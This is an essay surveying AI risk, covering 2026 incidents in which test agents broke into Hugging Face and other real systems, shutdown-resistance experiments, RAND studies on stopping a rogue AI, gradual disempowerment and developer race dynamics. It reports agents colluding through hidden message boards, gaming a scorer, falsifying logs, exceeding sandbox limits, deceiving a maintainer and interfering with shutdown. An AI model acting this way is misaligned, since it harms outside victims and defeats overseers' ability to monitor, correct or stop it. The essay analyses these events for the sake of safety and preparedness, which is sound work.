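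1. AI will at some point suffer a safety failure, which they define as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. With safety measures, we should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. We should not do what we expect to make things worse.

It follows that we should not adopt the safety measures. The three philosophers offer the argument as a puzzle and challenge anyone who finds the conclusion repugnant to say which premise is false.

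The argument is better than it sounds. In a made-up example, an AI system passes through four levels of power. A failure at the first level kills 10,000 people, and a failure at each later level kills ten times as many as the last. The chance of failure at each level is 50% without safety measures and 10% with them. If people give up on AI after the first failure, the expected number of deaths is 780,000 without safety measures and 820,000 with them. The measures remove four fifths of the risk at every level but slightly raise the expected deaths, because they make it less likely that a small disaster will lead people to give up on AI before a huge one happens.

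But this result depends on people stopping after the first failure. If they carry on, expected deaths are about 5.6 million without safety measures and 1.1 million with them. The result also changes if better measures cut the chance of failure at each level to 5%. Expected deaths would then fall to about 480,000 even if people did stop, because AI would probably get through all four levels without a failure.

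Cappelen and colleagues would reply that real AI has no fourth level at which the danger ends, and that no safety measure can stay good enough for ever. Every measure relies on fallible people and devices. Near-perfect safety requires very precise control, whereas a powerful system can do enormous damage just by acting at random. And even if AI's ability to protect people grows along with its ability to harm them, sooner or later the ability to harm will be greater for a while. These are good reasons to doubt that safety can keep up with unlimited growth in power, but they don't show that power must grow without limit. Cappelen and colleagues mention that people might choose not to build very powerful AI, but leave that possibility for later work.

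Premise 3 is also false of some of the most important safety measures. If people halt development, the system does not become more powerful. Monitoring can reveal a minor failure without making a major one more likely. The argument works best against measures that prevent minor failures and so give people the confidence to continue. In one scenario the paper describes, AI that seems safe attracts more funding and reaches dangerous levels sooner.

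The paper has a weaker answer to the objection that people learn from failures. It argues that if safety measures make one climb worse, they make every climb worse, by the same reasoning. But when people learn from a fall, the next climb is different. The value of a small failure therefore depends on what people do after it. In 2026 they had several to learn from, none of which caused anywhere near 10,000 deaths.

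### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent must break into a program through a particular flaw and bring back hidden text as proof. Its makers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be broken into in the intended way. To see what the models could do, OpenAI ran them with fewer safeguards than its customers get. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from each other.

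Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating an attack by AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), agents with impossible tasks found a way to leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and gained credentials to its internal messaging platform.

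The agents did all this to get a passing score. Within hours of making contact, they worked out how to produce the hidden text for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended flaw. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so they could have submitted their stolen answers days earlier and passed.

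Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some called it unethical. A few refused to take part, including one that described breaking into Hugging Face's machines as "clearly unethical". Another hesitated over running unauthorised code on the company's system, then went ahead when a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. METR found that 533 agents had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, and that over 90% of them quickly joined it. Ethical objections offer little protection if a message from another copy can overcome them this easily.

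The agents also tried to falsify the records of what they had done. At least 20% of those METR studied expressed interest in doing so, and about 7% of the transcripts contained some false entries, all of which appeared to be small, obvious trials. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. This is reassuring about their aims, but their abilities are more worrying because a record that can fool a scorer might also fool an engineer who relies on it.

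This problem is worse because the investigation relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so they had AI agents running that model do most of the analysis. METR noticed no lies in this work but can't rule them out, and it found the analysis too charitable in places. If people need AI systems to tell them whether other AI systems have misbehaved, they may get a warning only if the reporting systems are honest.

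On the other hand, the agents wrote out their plans in plain language. Models like these produce written reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act, and hardly any of the agents seemed to care who might read it. OpenAI had software that monitors this reasoning, which was a good way to see the attack coming, but it wasn't running the software on these tests. It believes its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI improved its monitors' ability to find this kind of behaviour as part of the investigation.

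Agents in OpenAI's training runs left their first unsanctioned message on 12 May and first reached the internet on 26 May. A team at the company noticed both in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not know how the agents were communicating. They had the affected software rebuilt, which happened to erase the agents' message board, and restarted the tests. The agents had a new board by 8 July. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company regards the episode as a failure of alignment as much as of security. It was also a failure to pass on a warning. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on others.

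### Other agents that attacked real targets

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The models were playing a game where they had to find a piece of information hidden on a simulated network. They had been told they had no internet access, but they did have it, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that ran the tests.

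Each incident involved a different model. The oldest, Opus 4.7, broke into a company that had the same name as its fictional target. It realised the company was real but carried on. In two of the four runs, it did so by persuading itself that a real company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public website, and 15 real systems ran it. Early on, it had reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be wrong, but it then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. The newest model, which Anthropic had built for internal research, compromised one company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

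Anthropic considers these incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models acted on false information. That is fair to the extent that the models believed the information, but Opus 4.7 continued after it had stopped believing it. Anthropic also finds the results consistent with more advanced models behaving better, though it says it would need more tests to be confident. Three incidents are very few. They also fit the pattern in Bostrom's story, where each smarter system behaves better than the last, so they will do little to reassure anyone who fears a treacherous turn.

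Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found something similar. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. Scientific American reports that AISI called this the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour on a real person without specific instructions to do so.

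AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and run them without the developers' safeguards against hacking. In some runs, faulty instructions also made the exercise seem impossible to solve unless the agent exceeded its limits. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but it says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because someone was vigilant.

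### How long the warnings took to arrive

The Australian government learned on 10 September that a Medicare portal had been accessed on 18 June. The table compares this case with the others. The times in brackets are counted from the first act.

| Case | First act | Discovery | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsanctioned messages in OpenAI's training runs | 12 May | Late May, by one team (about 2 weeks) | 5 August (85 days) |
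| Break-in at Hugging Face | 11 July | By 16 July, by Hugging Face (at most 5 days); 20 July, by OpenAI (9 days) | 16 July, by Hugging Face (5 days); 21 July, by OpenAI (10 days) |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | By 10 September (at most 84 days) | Government learned on 10 September (84 days) |
| Anthropic's three incidents | April | 23–24 July (12 to 16 weeks) | 30 July (13 to 17 weeks) |
| AISI's tests | 25 July | 28 July (3 days) | 4 August (10 days) |

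The date in the first row comes from a talk at the Black Hat security conference, which Willison (2026) used to reconstruct events inside OpenAI in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. According to Willison, OpenAI discovered it was responsible for the attack when it asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials involved and learned that they had already been revoked. The last date comes from Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

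Once people understood what was happening, they acted quickly. AISI ended all its runs within an hour of its alert, and Anthropic stopped its cyber tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. Most of the delay came earlier, when nobody was looking or people noticed something but didn't realise what it meant. Neither of the two victims Anthropic had reached by 30 July had detected the intrusion. If OpenAI had kept quiet about its own case, Anthropic might have taken much longer to look.

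The table probably understates how long detection takes, because it leaves out incidents that nobody has found. These agents also made little effort to hide from people, and one that tried to hide could take much longer to catch. But even a delay of up to 16 weeks is nearly as long as the four months the previous section's imaginary system took to double its power.

### Harm without a rebellion

All of these agents did or attempted harm while people could still stop them. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July, and OpenAI began shutting down the tests on 19 July, although by then some of the agents had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI later deactivated and encrypted the model that had done most of the damage instead of deleting it. The company also paused some of its training. Evidently some systems become dangerous before they become unbeatable, which leaves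 people time to respond.

No case provides evidence that an agent aimed to replace humanity or to do anything beyond finishing its task. Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report on the attack, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The agents pursued a harmless-sounding goal by means that nobody had expected, which is closer to Bostrom's other example than to an early version of the turn he described, in which a hostile system stops pretending. A stronger system could do far more damage in the same way without being hostile.

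METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but that they could not make it very hard to shut down. It expected this to change substantially within months, so our ability to stop these agents may not tell us much about the next ones. METR had to let companies withdraw silently and remove non-public information, so its conclusions may be somewhat incomplete.

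### Do models resist being switched off?

Some of the agents in the July attack deliberately ended their own runs to get information for the others, which they would have been less likely to do if they had feared being shut down. But agents that will sacrifice themselves for a group may be harder to deal with than agents that protect themselves, because switching off one does little to deter the rest.

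*Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) describes the best-known experiments on shutdown, run by Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour. A model works through a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, a message warns it that the machine will shut down if it asks for the next problem. The researchers record whether the model interferes with the shutdown so that it can finish. In an early version, OpenAI's o3 interfered in 79 of 100 runs. When explicitly told to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7 of 100. In later versions with other models and wordings, the rate reached 97% in some cases.

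Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, think these models were confused rather than defiant. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), they point out that the models were told both to finish the problems and to accept a shutdown that would prevent them from finishing. When they told the models that the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared. Palisade's own results partly support this explanation, since clearer and more emphatic instructions usually reduced resistance. But wording that suggested the model's survival was at stake also affected resistance, which is harder to explain if the models were only trying to work out which order to follow. Some models also obeyed the shutdown instruction less when it appeared in the developer's standing instructions, where it should have carried more weight.

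The experiments show that a model can prevent its own shutdown just because this helps with something as trivial as a maths problem, but not that models value their own survival. Operators would want a shutdown to work even if they had phrased an earlier instruction badly, so confusion about the instructions only partly excuses the model. A model that blocks a shutdown in a laboratory at least reveals the problem, whereas a more capable one, according to the treacherous turn argument, would comply until it no longer had to.

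### Whether models know they are being tested

To comply at the right times, a model has to know when people are testing it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen example of real use about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group and 50% for guessing. These models were good at recognising tests but far from perfect, and newer ones may well be better.

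The study did not measure whether models that recognised a test behaved differently because of it. In July's attack, however, agents spent days reasoning about how they would be scored. They were wrong about what the scorer checked, but they were already trying to make their behaviour look good to it.

The other 2026 cases involve the opposite mistake. Mythos 5 attacked real systems after deciding they were simulated, and AISI could not establish how far its agents believed they were in a fictional scenario. A model that has learned to expect convincing imitations may stop believing that anything is real, so making tests indistinguishable from reality may not make models behave well everywhere. Such a model could behave badly in a real situation because it thinks nobody can get hurt, or behave well in one because it thinks it is being graded.

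## Could humans win once a successor can threaten them?

OpenAI could stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face because they were running in its own tests. A successor that had escaped onto other people's computers would be much harder to stop. Anyone who wants to wait until a successor can harm people before resisting it is betting that humans could still win at that point. A few researchers have started to work out how humans would try.

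### Why there may be no plug to pull

Cutting the power stops a program that runs on one computer, but it may not stop an AI model, because a copy of the model's weights works as well as the original on any hardware powerful enough to run it. Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) points out that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run in several data centres, and that a rogue system would quickly copy itself to any other servers it could reach. If operators then switched off 99 of 100 copies, the remaining copy could make more. The servers might belong to dozens of companies in different countries, and some might also be handling a hospital's records.

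The size of the strongest AI models helps human defenders for now. These models need racks of specialised chips, which use a lot of electricity and usually have an owner who would notice that they were in use. A dangerous system that could run on a laptop could hide in far more places.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides stopping such a system into two stages. Containment takes away what the system needs to operate: data centres, networks, robots, factories and electrical power. Neutralisation then removes the system. If people skip the second stage, the threat returns as soon as they turn everything back on. Gruetzemacher imagines a system that has split up its weights and hidden the pieces on many phones and home computers, along with a small program that monitors the news and reassembles the system when the authorities are reported to be restoring the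 network. The system would run very slowly, but it would know why its first attempt had failed. People could guard against this by replacing the hardware or leaving the network off for good, but Gruetzemacher doubts that they would do either.

### A nuclear pulse

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Michael Vermeer (2025), a scientist at the American think tank RAND, examines three last resorts, one of which is to break electronics worldwide. He considers only measures that could have a global effect and that the United States might carry out alone at short notice. He assumes that the AI has spread or soon will, can survive without human maintenance, and is about to cause a catastrophe. He leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, so his results apply to the worst case, not to every case in which an AI escapes.

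A nuclear warhead detonated high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse, which induces a sudden voltage in wires and circuits on the ground. The peak could put 500 volts across an antenna one centimetre long, enough to destroy small components connected to it. But the strongest part of the pulse covers only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Iceland, and a bigger bomb hardly strengthens the pulse. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. The attackers would also have to space out the detonations, because the atmosphere takes time to recover after each one.

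Nobody can know how much equipment this would destroy without trying it. A windowless building with metal walls reduces the pulse to about a tenth of its strength, and large computing facilities may have similar protection. Long power lines, however, pick up a great deal of energy. The pulse might therefore black out cities but leave many of the AI's processors intact. Data centres would lose outside power, but so would hospitals, water pumps and the people fighting the AI. If the AI had shielded robots or good backups, it might recover before humans did.

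Other nuclear powers would also see American warheads exploding over their territory, and they might retaliate before anyone could explain. Vermeer concludes that the electromagnetic pulse may not be a viable option. People would have to attack most of the world unless they knew where the AI was running, in which case they would have less destructive ways to stop it.

### Shutting down the internet

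Vermeer considers three ways of shutting down the internet to stop the AI from spreading and keep its copies from coordinating.

One way to shut down the internet is to attack routing, the system by which networks tell each other where to send data. If all the largest network companies withdrew their routes at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. The United States would need control of nearly all of these companies, and most of them are probably based abroad. Another way is to attack the directory that turns names, such as web addresses, into the numbers that computers use. Twelve organisations run its central servers, nine of them American and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. This makes the directory an easier target, but many computers keep their own copies of the entries, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. An AI could also store the numbers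 and do without the directory, which exists mainly for human convenience.

The third way is to disconnect the cables. Vermeer thinks that disabling the 10 or 20 busiest internet exchange points, together with key groups of undersea cables, could disrupt a large majority of traffic. Cutting every connection would be harder, because there are over 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, as well as satellites and large companies' private networks.

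Shutting down the internet would do enormous damage to people, who now use it to run payments, factories, traffic control and emergency services. Vermeer thinks that attacks on routing or the directory might work for a time, and that a complete physical disconnection is probably infeasible. None of the three methods would delete any copies of the AI, so people would still have to organise a search for them, without the internet.

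### Sending AI after AI

The last option is specialised software that spreads from computer to computer the way the rogue system does. Vermeer describes two kinds. "Digital vermin", an idea he credits to his colleague Edward Geist, would fill computers with useless work, leaving the rogue system less computing capacity. A hunter/killer AI would look for the rogue system's copies and delete them.

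The vermin would need to adapt quickly enough to survive in computers the rogue was defending. Their makers could build in a switch to turn them off after the crisis, but the rogue might find and use it. The hunter's problem is deeper, because it must be able to beat a capable opponent that has no restrictions and also stay under human control. Vermeer suspects that no system could do both. If the hunter escaped too, people would face two rogue systems. However, the hunter's owners could give it whole data centres, while the rogue would have to steal its computing power piece by piece.

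Vermeer considers this option more likely to work than the other two. It would also do the least damage to infrastructure, but nobody has shown that such tools could beat a sophisticated rogue. Gruetzemacher, who reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication, would use them mainly for neutralisation. He argues that they act too slowly to contain the rogue because they don't cut it off from power or networks.

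Vermeer suggests combining the three, with the nuclear pulse held back until everything else has failed. Even a partial shutdown might make the difference between winning and losing. Suppose each copy of a rogue system makes one new copy a day, and hunters then delete 40% of all the copies. The total grows by 20% a day. If a partial shutdown halves the rate of copying, the total shrinks by 10% a day, and a thousand copies fall to one in a little over two months. But hunters travel over the same networks. If the shutdown also reduced the share they deleted from 40% to 30%, the number of copies would grow by 5% a day. The last copies would probably also be the best hidden, so a real hunt would slow towards the end.

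### The Robot Insurgency exercise

All of this assumes that people know what they are fighting. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2025 RAND exercise in which the participants didn't. Across four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, a total of 50 participants played senior members of the US National Security Council and had two hours to decide what to recommend to the president.

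In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. The players must choose a response and decide how to prevent another attack. In the second turn, a week later, investigators have confirmed that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread around the world and begun to take over factories, and they don't communicate with anyone.

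The players found that the right response depended almost entirely on who was behind the attack. If it was China, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to move forces to deter China from acting against Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. They could hardly threaten China and ask for its help at the same time. Such uncertainty about the culprit is plausible, since OpenAI took nine days in July 2026 to realise that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face.

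Some measures, which the players called "no-regret" responses, made sense whoever was responsible. They included defending critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that the attackers might have entered, and disabling dangerous robots and vehicles. But the players didn't know which machines were most at risk or whether the government could switch them off. Many came from foreign manufacturers. Players in one run pointed out that the agents might have got into the phone network, so officials could not trust the calls they used to coordinate their response. Others disagreed about whether to ask the public to destroy suspect machines, because people might smash equipment the country needed.

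Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by the second turn, but this isn't strong evidence that it would be. RAND wrote the second turn in advance, so nothing the players did in the first could stop the agents from spreading. Nobody played the AI, so it never made a mistake, fell for a trick or made a move that surprised the designers. The players also had no preparation, and RAND made small changes to the scenario between runs. Thirty-three of the 50 players were analysts from RAND and other research organisations, and in one run nine of the 12 were junior analysts. The exercise is much better evidence about what officials would need to know than about who would win. Smith and colleagues use it mainly to list plans and abilities that the government lacks.

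### What to prepare beforehand

The players most wanted experts who could analyse an unfamiliar AI quickly, infrastructure that could survive an attack, and a plan written before the crisis. They also wanted a private channel to China for discussing rogue AI, because building trust takes time they could not spare.

An emergency plan has to specify when it begins. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should set off an emergency response. It recommends that developers agree on procedures for starting a response and practise them, that governments consider making developers report incidents, and that employees who raise the alarm get legal protection. RAND later ran three exercises in which senior officials from Germany, the Netherlands and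 France dealt with criminals misusing a fictional AI model that the government had backed. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that the officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis when they could have been responding. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of how dangerous its model was.

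Governments have started to plan for AI emergencies. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. But listing them doesn't establish whom an official should call outside working hours, or whether she may cut off a data centre without asking a minister.

Gruetzemacher proposes that the authorities wait to use a measure until the AI has done about as much damage as the measure would do. This would keep them from blacking out a country over a minor fault, but a better rule would compare the damage a measure would do with the damage it is likely to prevent. Suppose a system has just escaped and harmed nobody, a network shutdown would cost $100 billion, and there is a 10% chance that the system will otherwise do $10 trillion of damage. The expected loss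 from doing nothing is $1 trillion, ten times the cost of the shutdown, yet under Gruetzemacher's rule officials would wait. He argues elsewhere in the same paper that a system is easiest to contain just after it escapes, when it has usually done very little damage.

Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception and other dangerous behaviour, places more emphasis on what people allow a system to do. In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) recommend giving each system only the tools and permissions its task requires, and taking particular care in settings such as the armed forces, power grids and AI research. For example, an assistant that schedules hospital appointments does not need permission to change prescriptions. A great advantage of this advice is that people can follow it without working out the system's goals.

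Stix and colleagues expect commercial pressure to wear these limits down until society reaches a "state of vulnerability", in which some AI system has enough access and ability to cause a disaster if it malfunctions. They think a disaster would then be very likely eventually, because nobody can guarantee that a system will never fail. That conclusion depends on how fast the risk falls. With a constant 1% risk each year, the chance of at least one disaster in a century is 63%. But if the risk started at 1% and better safeguards halved it every year, the chance of a disaster ever happening would be only about 2%. Stix and colleagues are right that the risk won't reach zero, but people could still be reasonably safe if it fell fast enough.

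Other measures could let people win a fight they would otherwise lose. Gruetzemacher suggests that robots should stop working unless they regularly receive coded permission from human-controlled equipment, and that every large power station should have a shutdown switch that hackers cannot override. He would also stockpile food and medicine. Leaders who know that the population can survive two weeks without networks are more likely to shut the networks down when necessary, and an AI that expects them to do so has less reason to attack.

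Another RAND paper argues that such measures could work because even a superintelligence cannot break the laws of physics or guess a long enough password. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on that paper, replies that attackers usually go round such barriers. The Stuxnet computer worm reached machines that had no internet connection, and an AI could get a password by persuading someone to hand it over. Requiring several people to agree would help. If an AI had an even chance of persuading any one guard, it would have only a 3% chance of persuading all five guards in a group, provided that each decided independently. But guards who work together, read the same news and fear the same threat might all give in to the same argument. The commentary also argues that probably nobody could protect every weapon, reservoir and power station this way, and that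 the work could take years. These are good reasons to start early rather than wait for a threat and then improvise.

### When nothing attacks

Unlike the earlier scenarios, gradual disempowerment involves no enemy, not even a hidden one. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that the economy, culture and the state have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people to run. As AI takes over the work, the incentive for these systems to serve people weakens.

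Companies replace workers with AI when AI is cheaper or better. A company that keeps its human staff out of loyalty loses customers to one that doesn't. As wages make up a smaller share of income, workers have less to spend relative to the owners of machines, and perhaps the machines themselves, so businesses respond less to what ordinary people want. More of the economy could go towards making things for other businesses, such as chips for the data centres that design chips.

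Culture changes in a similar way. Until now, people have written the songs, sermons and newspapers and decided which ideas to pass on. Ideas that ruined their believers' lives tended to lose believers. If AI systems write most of what people read, and increasingly read each other's work, ideas can spread because they hold attention or suit the AI systems. A lonely man who talks to an AI companion every evening may be perfectly content and also come to share the views it expresses.

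The state is the hardest of the three to replace as a protector. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight in the army, so citizens can get concessions by striking, refusing to serve or rebelling. A government that taxed AI companies and relied on AI officials and police would not need citizens' cooperation. People might keep the vote, but it would matter less and less. Rulers of some oil-rich states already have less need to bargain with taxpayers because they can live off oil revenue.

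These changes also block the obvious remedies for each other. Workers who lose their jobs would normally turn to the state for help, but the state's revenue now comes from the companies that replaced them with AI. Voters might demand a change of policy, but much of their information comes from AI systems.

None of this is certain to happen. Voters could tax AI companies heavily while they still have the power to do so, and shares in those companies could go to everyone. Losing control also doesn't require a superintelligence. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably achieve them, and point out that humans can lose it without any AI gaining it. There might then be nobody in control, human or AI.

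A plan that waits for a threat would never start if AI replaced human workers gradually. If AI took over a tenth of the remaining human work every year, it would take over half of the work in about seven years and 90% in 22. The amount it took over would shrink each year, and nobody could point to a moment when a useful tool became a danger. Reversing course would become harder as the people who knew how to do the work retired. Humans might eventually be unable to take over again, even if no machine had ever refused an order.

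Emergency planning has little to offer here. Stix and colleagues leave human disempowerment out of their study because it is so uncertain. Gruetzemacher includes it as "slow capture" and groups it with the accidents for which he recommends circuit breakers, automatic safeguards like those that halt trading when share prices crash. But circuit breakers respond to sudden changes, and slow capture has none. A safeguard would have to measure dependence instead. For example, a government could require its tax office to show every year that human staff could take over within a month, and to stop automating further if they couldn't. Kulveit and colleagues make broader proposals of this kind, which Chin and colleagues summarise as measuring how far people have lost influence, limiting AI's influence and strengthening humans' influence.

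### Could peaceful displacement be good?

Matthew Barnett, who co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the economy, thinks this worry conflates a violent AI takeover with AIs gaining wealth and influence lawfully, by working and trading. A violent takeover would be terrible, but he thinks the lawful path could be good for everyone. Every generation hands the world to successors with different values, and we don't usually call this a catastrophe.

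His case is strongest on living standards. If humans went from owning everything to owning 1% of an economy that had grown a thousandfold, they would be ten times richer. Retired people already live well on the work of others, and few wish they were still in charge at work.

But retired people have votes, and children who care about them. A right to 1% of the economy is worth something only if somebody enforces it, and the process that made humans unnecessary as workers would also make them unnecessary to whoever ran the courts and the police. AIs might respect human property to keep their own property safe. But many powerful groups have kept strict property rights among themselves while taking land from others, and AIs might do the same.

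It is also unclear whether people would have agreed to such a handover. They might sensibly choose a cheaper accountant, a safer car and a more patient teacher, but nobody would have asked them whether they accepted the combined effect of these choices. A company that automates because its rivals do isn't really choosing either. The comparison with generations is weak for a similar reason, because parents spend twenty years shaping the children who replace them and are usually happy with how they turn out.

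The best test of Barnett's peaceful future is whether humans would keep enough power to slow or undo the transition. If they did, they could enjoy the wealth and let AIs prosper alongside them, losing some relative influence but not control of their future. If they could not undo it, they would depend on the goodwill of beings that no longer needed them. That might turn out well, but it could also go badly without any violence, so being peaceful is not enough to recommend the transition.

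### When late resistance has its best chance

Where there is a rogue system to fight, its head start may matter more than its intelligence. Suppose the developer in the earlier example, whose system hid copies of itself on outside servers, detects the escape within hours. The copies are in two rented data centres, running on chips the system cannot make and electricity it cannot generate. The developer has already agreed with the data centres' owners that a named engineer may order a shutdown at any hour. It warns other governments, which know whom to call and have practised for this. Customers lose a useful service for a week and do things by hand. The system is still in what Gruetzemacher calls the self-exfiltration window, the short time after a system becomes independent but before it has secured backup hardware or spread widely. People have a good chance of winning at this stage, even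 against a system cleverer than they are, because it has no other hardware to run on.

Now suppose that the same system escapes three years later and nobody notices for four months. It has copies in 40 countries. Banks and hospitals depend on it, so turning it off would kill patients, and robots can keep some of its power stations and factories running. Officials spend the first week arguing about whether China is to blame. The available weapons are roughly the ones Vermeer examined, and each might do more harm to people than to the system.

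People control most of what separates these cases. They can decide how quickly to look for escapes, whether to let machines run the power stations and whether to keep staff who can work without AI. They can also stop a system before they are sure it is dangerous. But a system capable of Bostrom's treacherous turn would wait for the second case before acting, so late resistance is most likely to succeed against a system too impatient or clumsy to wait.

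## Can a creator stop early while its rivals go on?

If a capable successor would wait until people could no longer beat it, the safest time to stop it is before anyone builds it. A developer can decide not to build the next system, but it can't decide for the other companies trying to build one, so it might give up its business and still leave the world about as dangerous as before.

### The price of stopping alone

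Suppose two equally advanced developers, A and B, each choose whether to stop or go on. If both go on, each makes a profit of 10. If only one goes on, it takes the whole market and makes 20, while the other makes nothing. If both stop, each makes 6 from the products it already sells. The chance of a catastrophe, which would cost each of them 100, is 10% if both go on, 8% if only one does, and zero if both stop. The table shows each developer's profit minus its expected loss from a catastrophe, with A's result first.

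| | B stops | B goes on |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 6, 6 | −8, 12 |
| A goes on | 12, −8 | 0, 0 |

A and B each do better by going on, whatever the other does. So both go on and get 0, although each would have got 6 if both had stopped. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If only A stops, its sacrifice does little for the rest of the world, because the chance of a catastrophe falls only from 10% to 8%.

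The numbers are invented, and the result changes if the danger doubles, to 20% if both go on and 16% if only one does. Going on alone is then worth 4 to A, less than the 6 it would get if both stopped. A would now stop if it could be sure that B would too, but it still wouldn't stop alone, since that would leave it with −16. The developers would mainly need a way to reassure each other, whereas in the first case they would also need penalties, because each would be tempted to cheat on an agreement.

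If we vary the danger further and keep everything else in proportion, we find that a developer would rather race than have both sides stop if it puts the chance of catastrophe below 4%, and that it will stop regardless of what its rival does only if it puts the chance above 50%. Real developers disagree about the danger, and one that puts the chance at 2% will go on whatever its more worried rival does.

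The table also treats the two developers as equally careful. If A is more careful than B, A's departure could increase the danger by leaving B in the lead. This concern is valid, but it also gives A a convenient reason to continue, so A's claim to be more careful deserves suspicion. The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) observes in *Keep the Future Human* that every company and country in the race believes it would be the best steward of the power AI brings.

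### When stopping alone still helps

The argument for going on is weakest when the developer's own system is the immediate threat. If its agents are breaking into other people's computers, a rival's progress is no reason to leave them running, because nearly all of the danger comes from the developer, which can remove that danger by stopping.

A developer with a large lead can also stop for a while without falling behind. With a lead of 12 months, it could stop completely for a year before its rival caught up. Or it could work at half speed for two years and make one year's progress in that time. Either way, it delays its work by 12 months, the length of its lead.

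No creator seems to be far enough ahead to stop for long before its rivals catch up. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that no more than a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. Yet The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. By his figures, the United States alone could barely stop for a year before Chinese developers caught up, and a single company's rivals would catch up much sooner. A leader could stop for longer if its rivals make much of their progress by copying it, because they would have less to copy once it slowed down.

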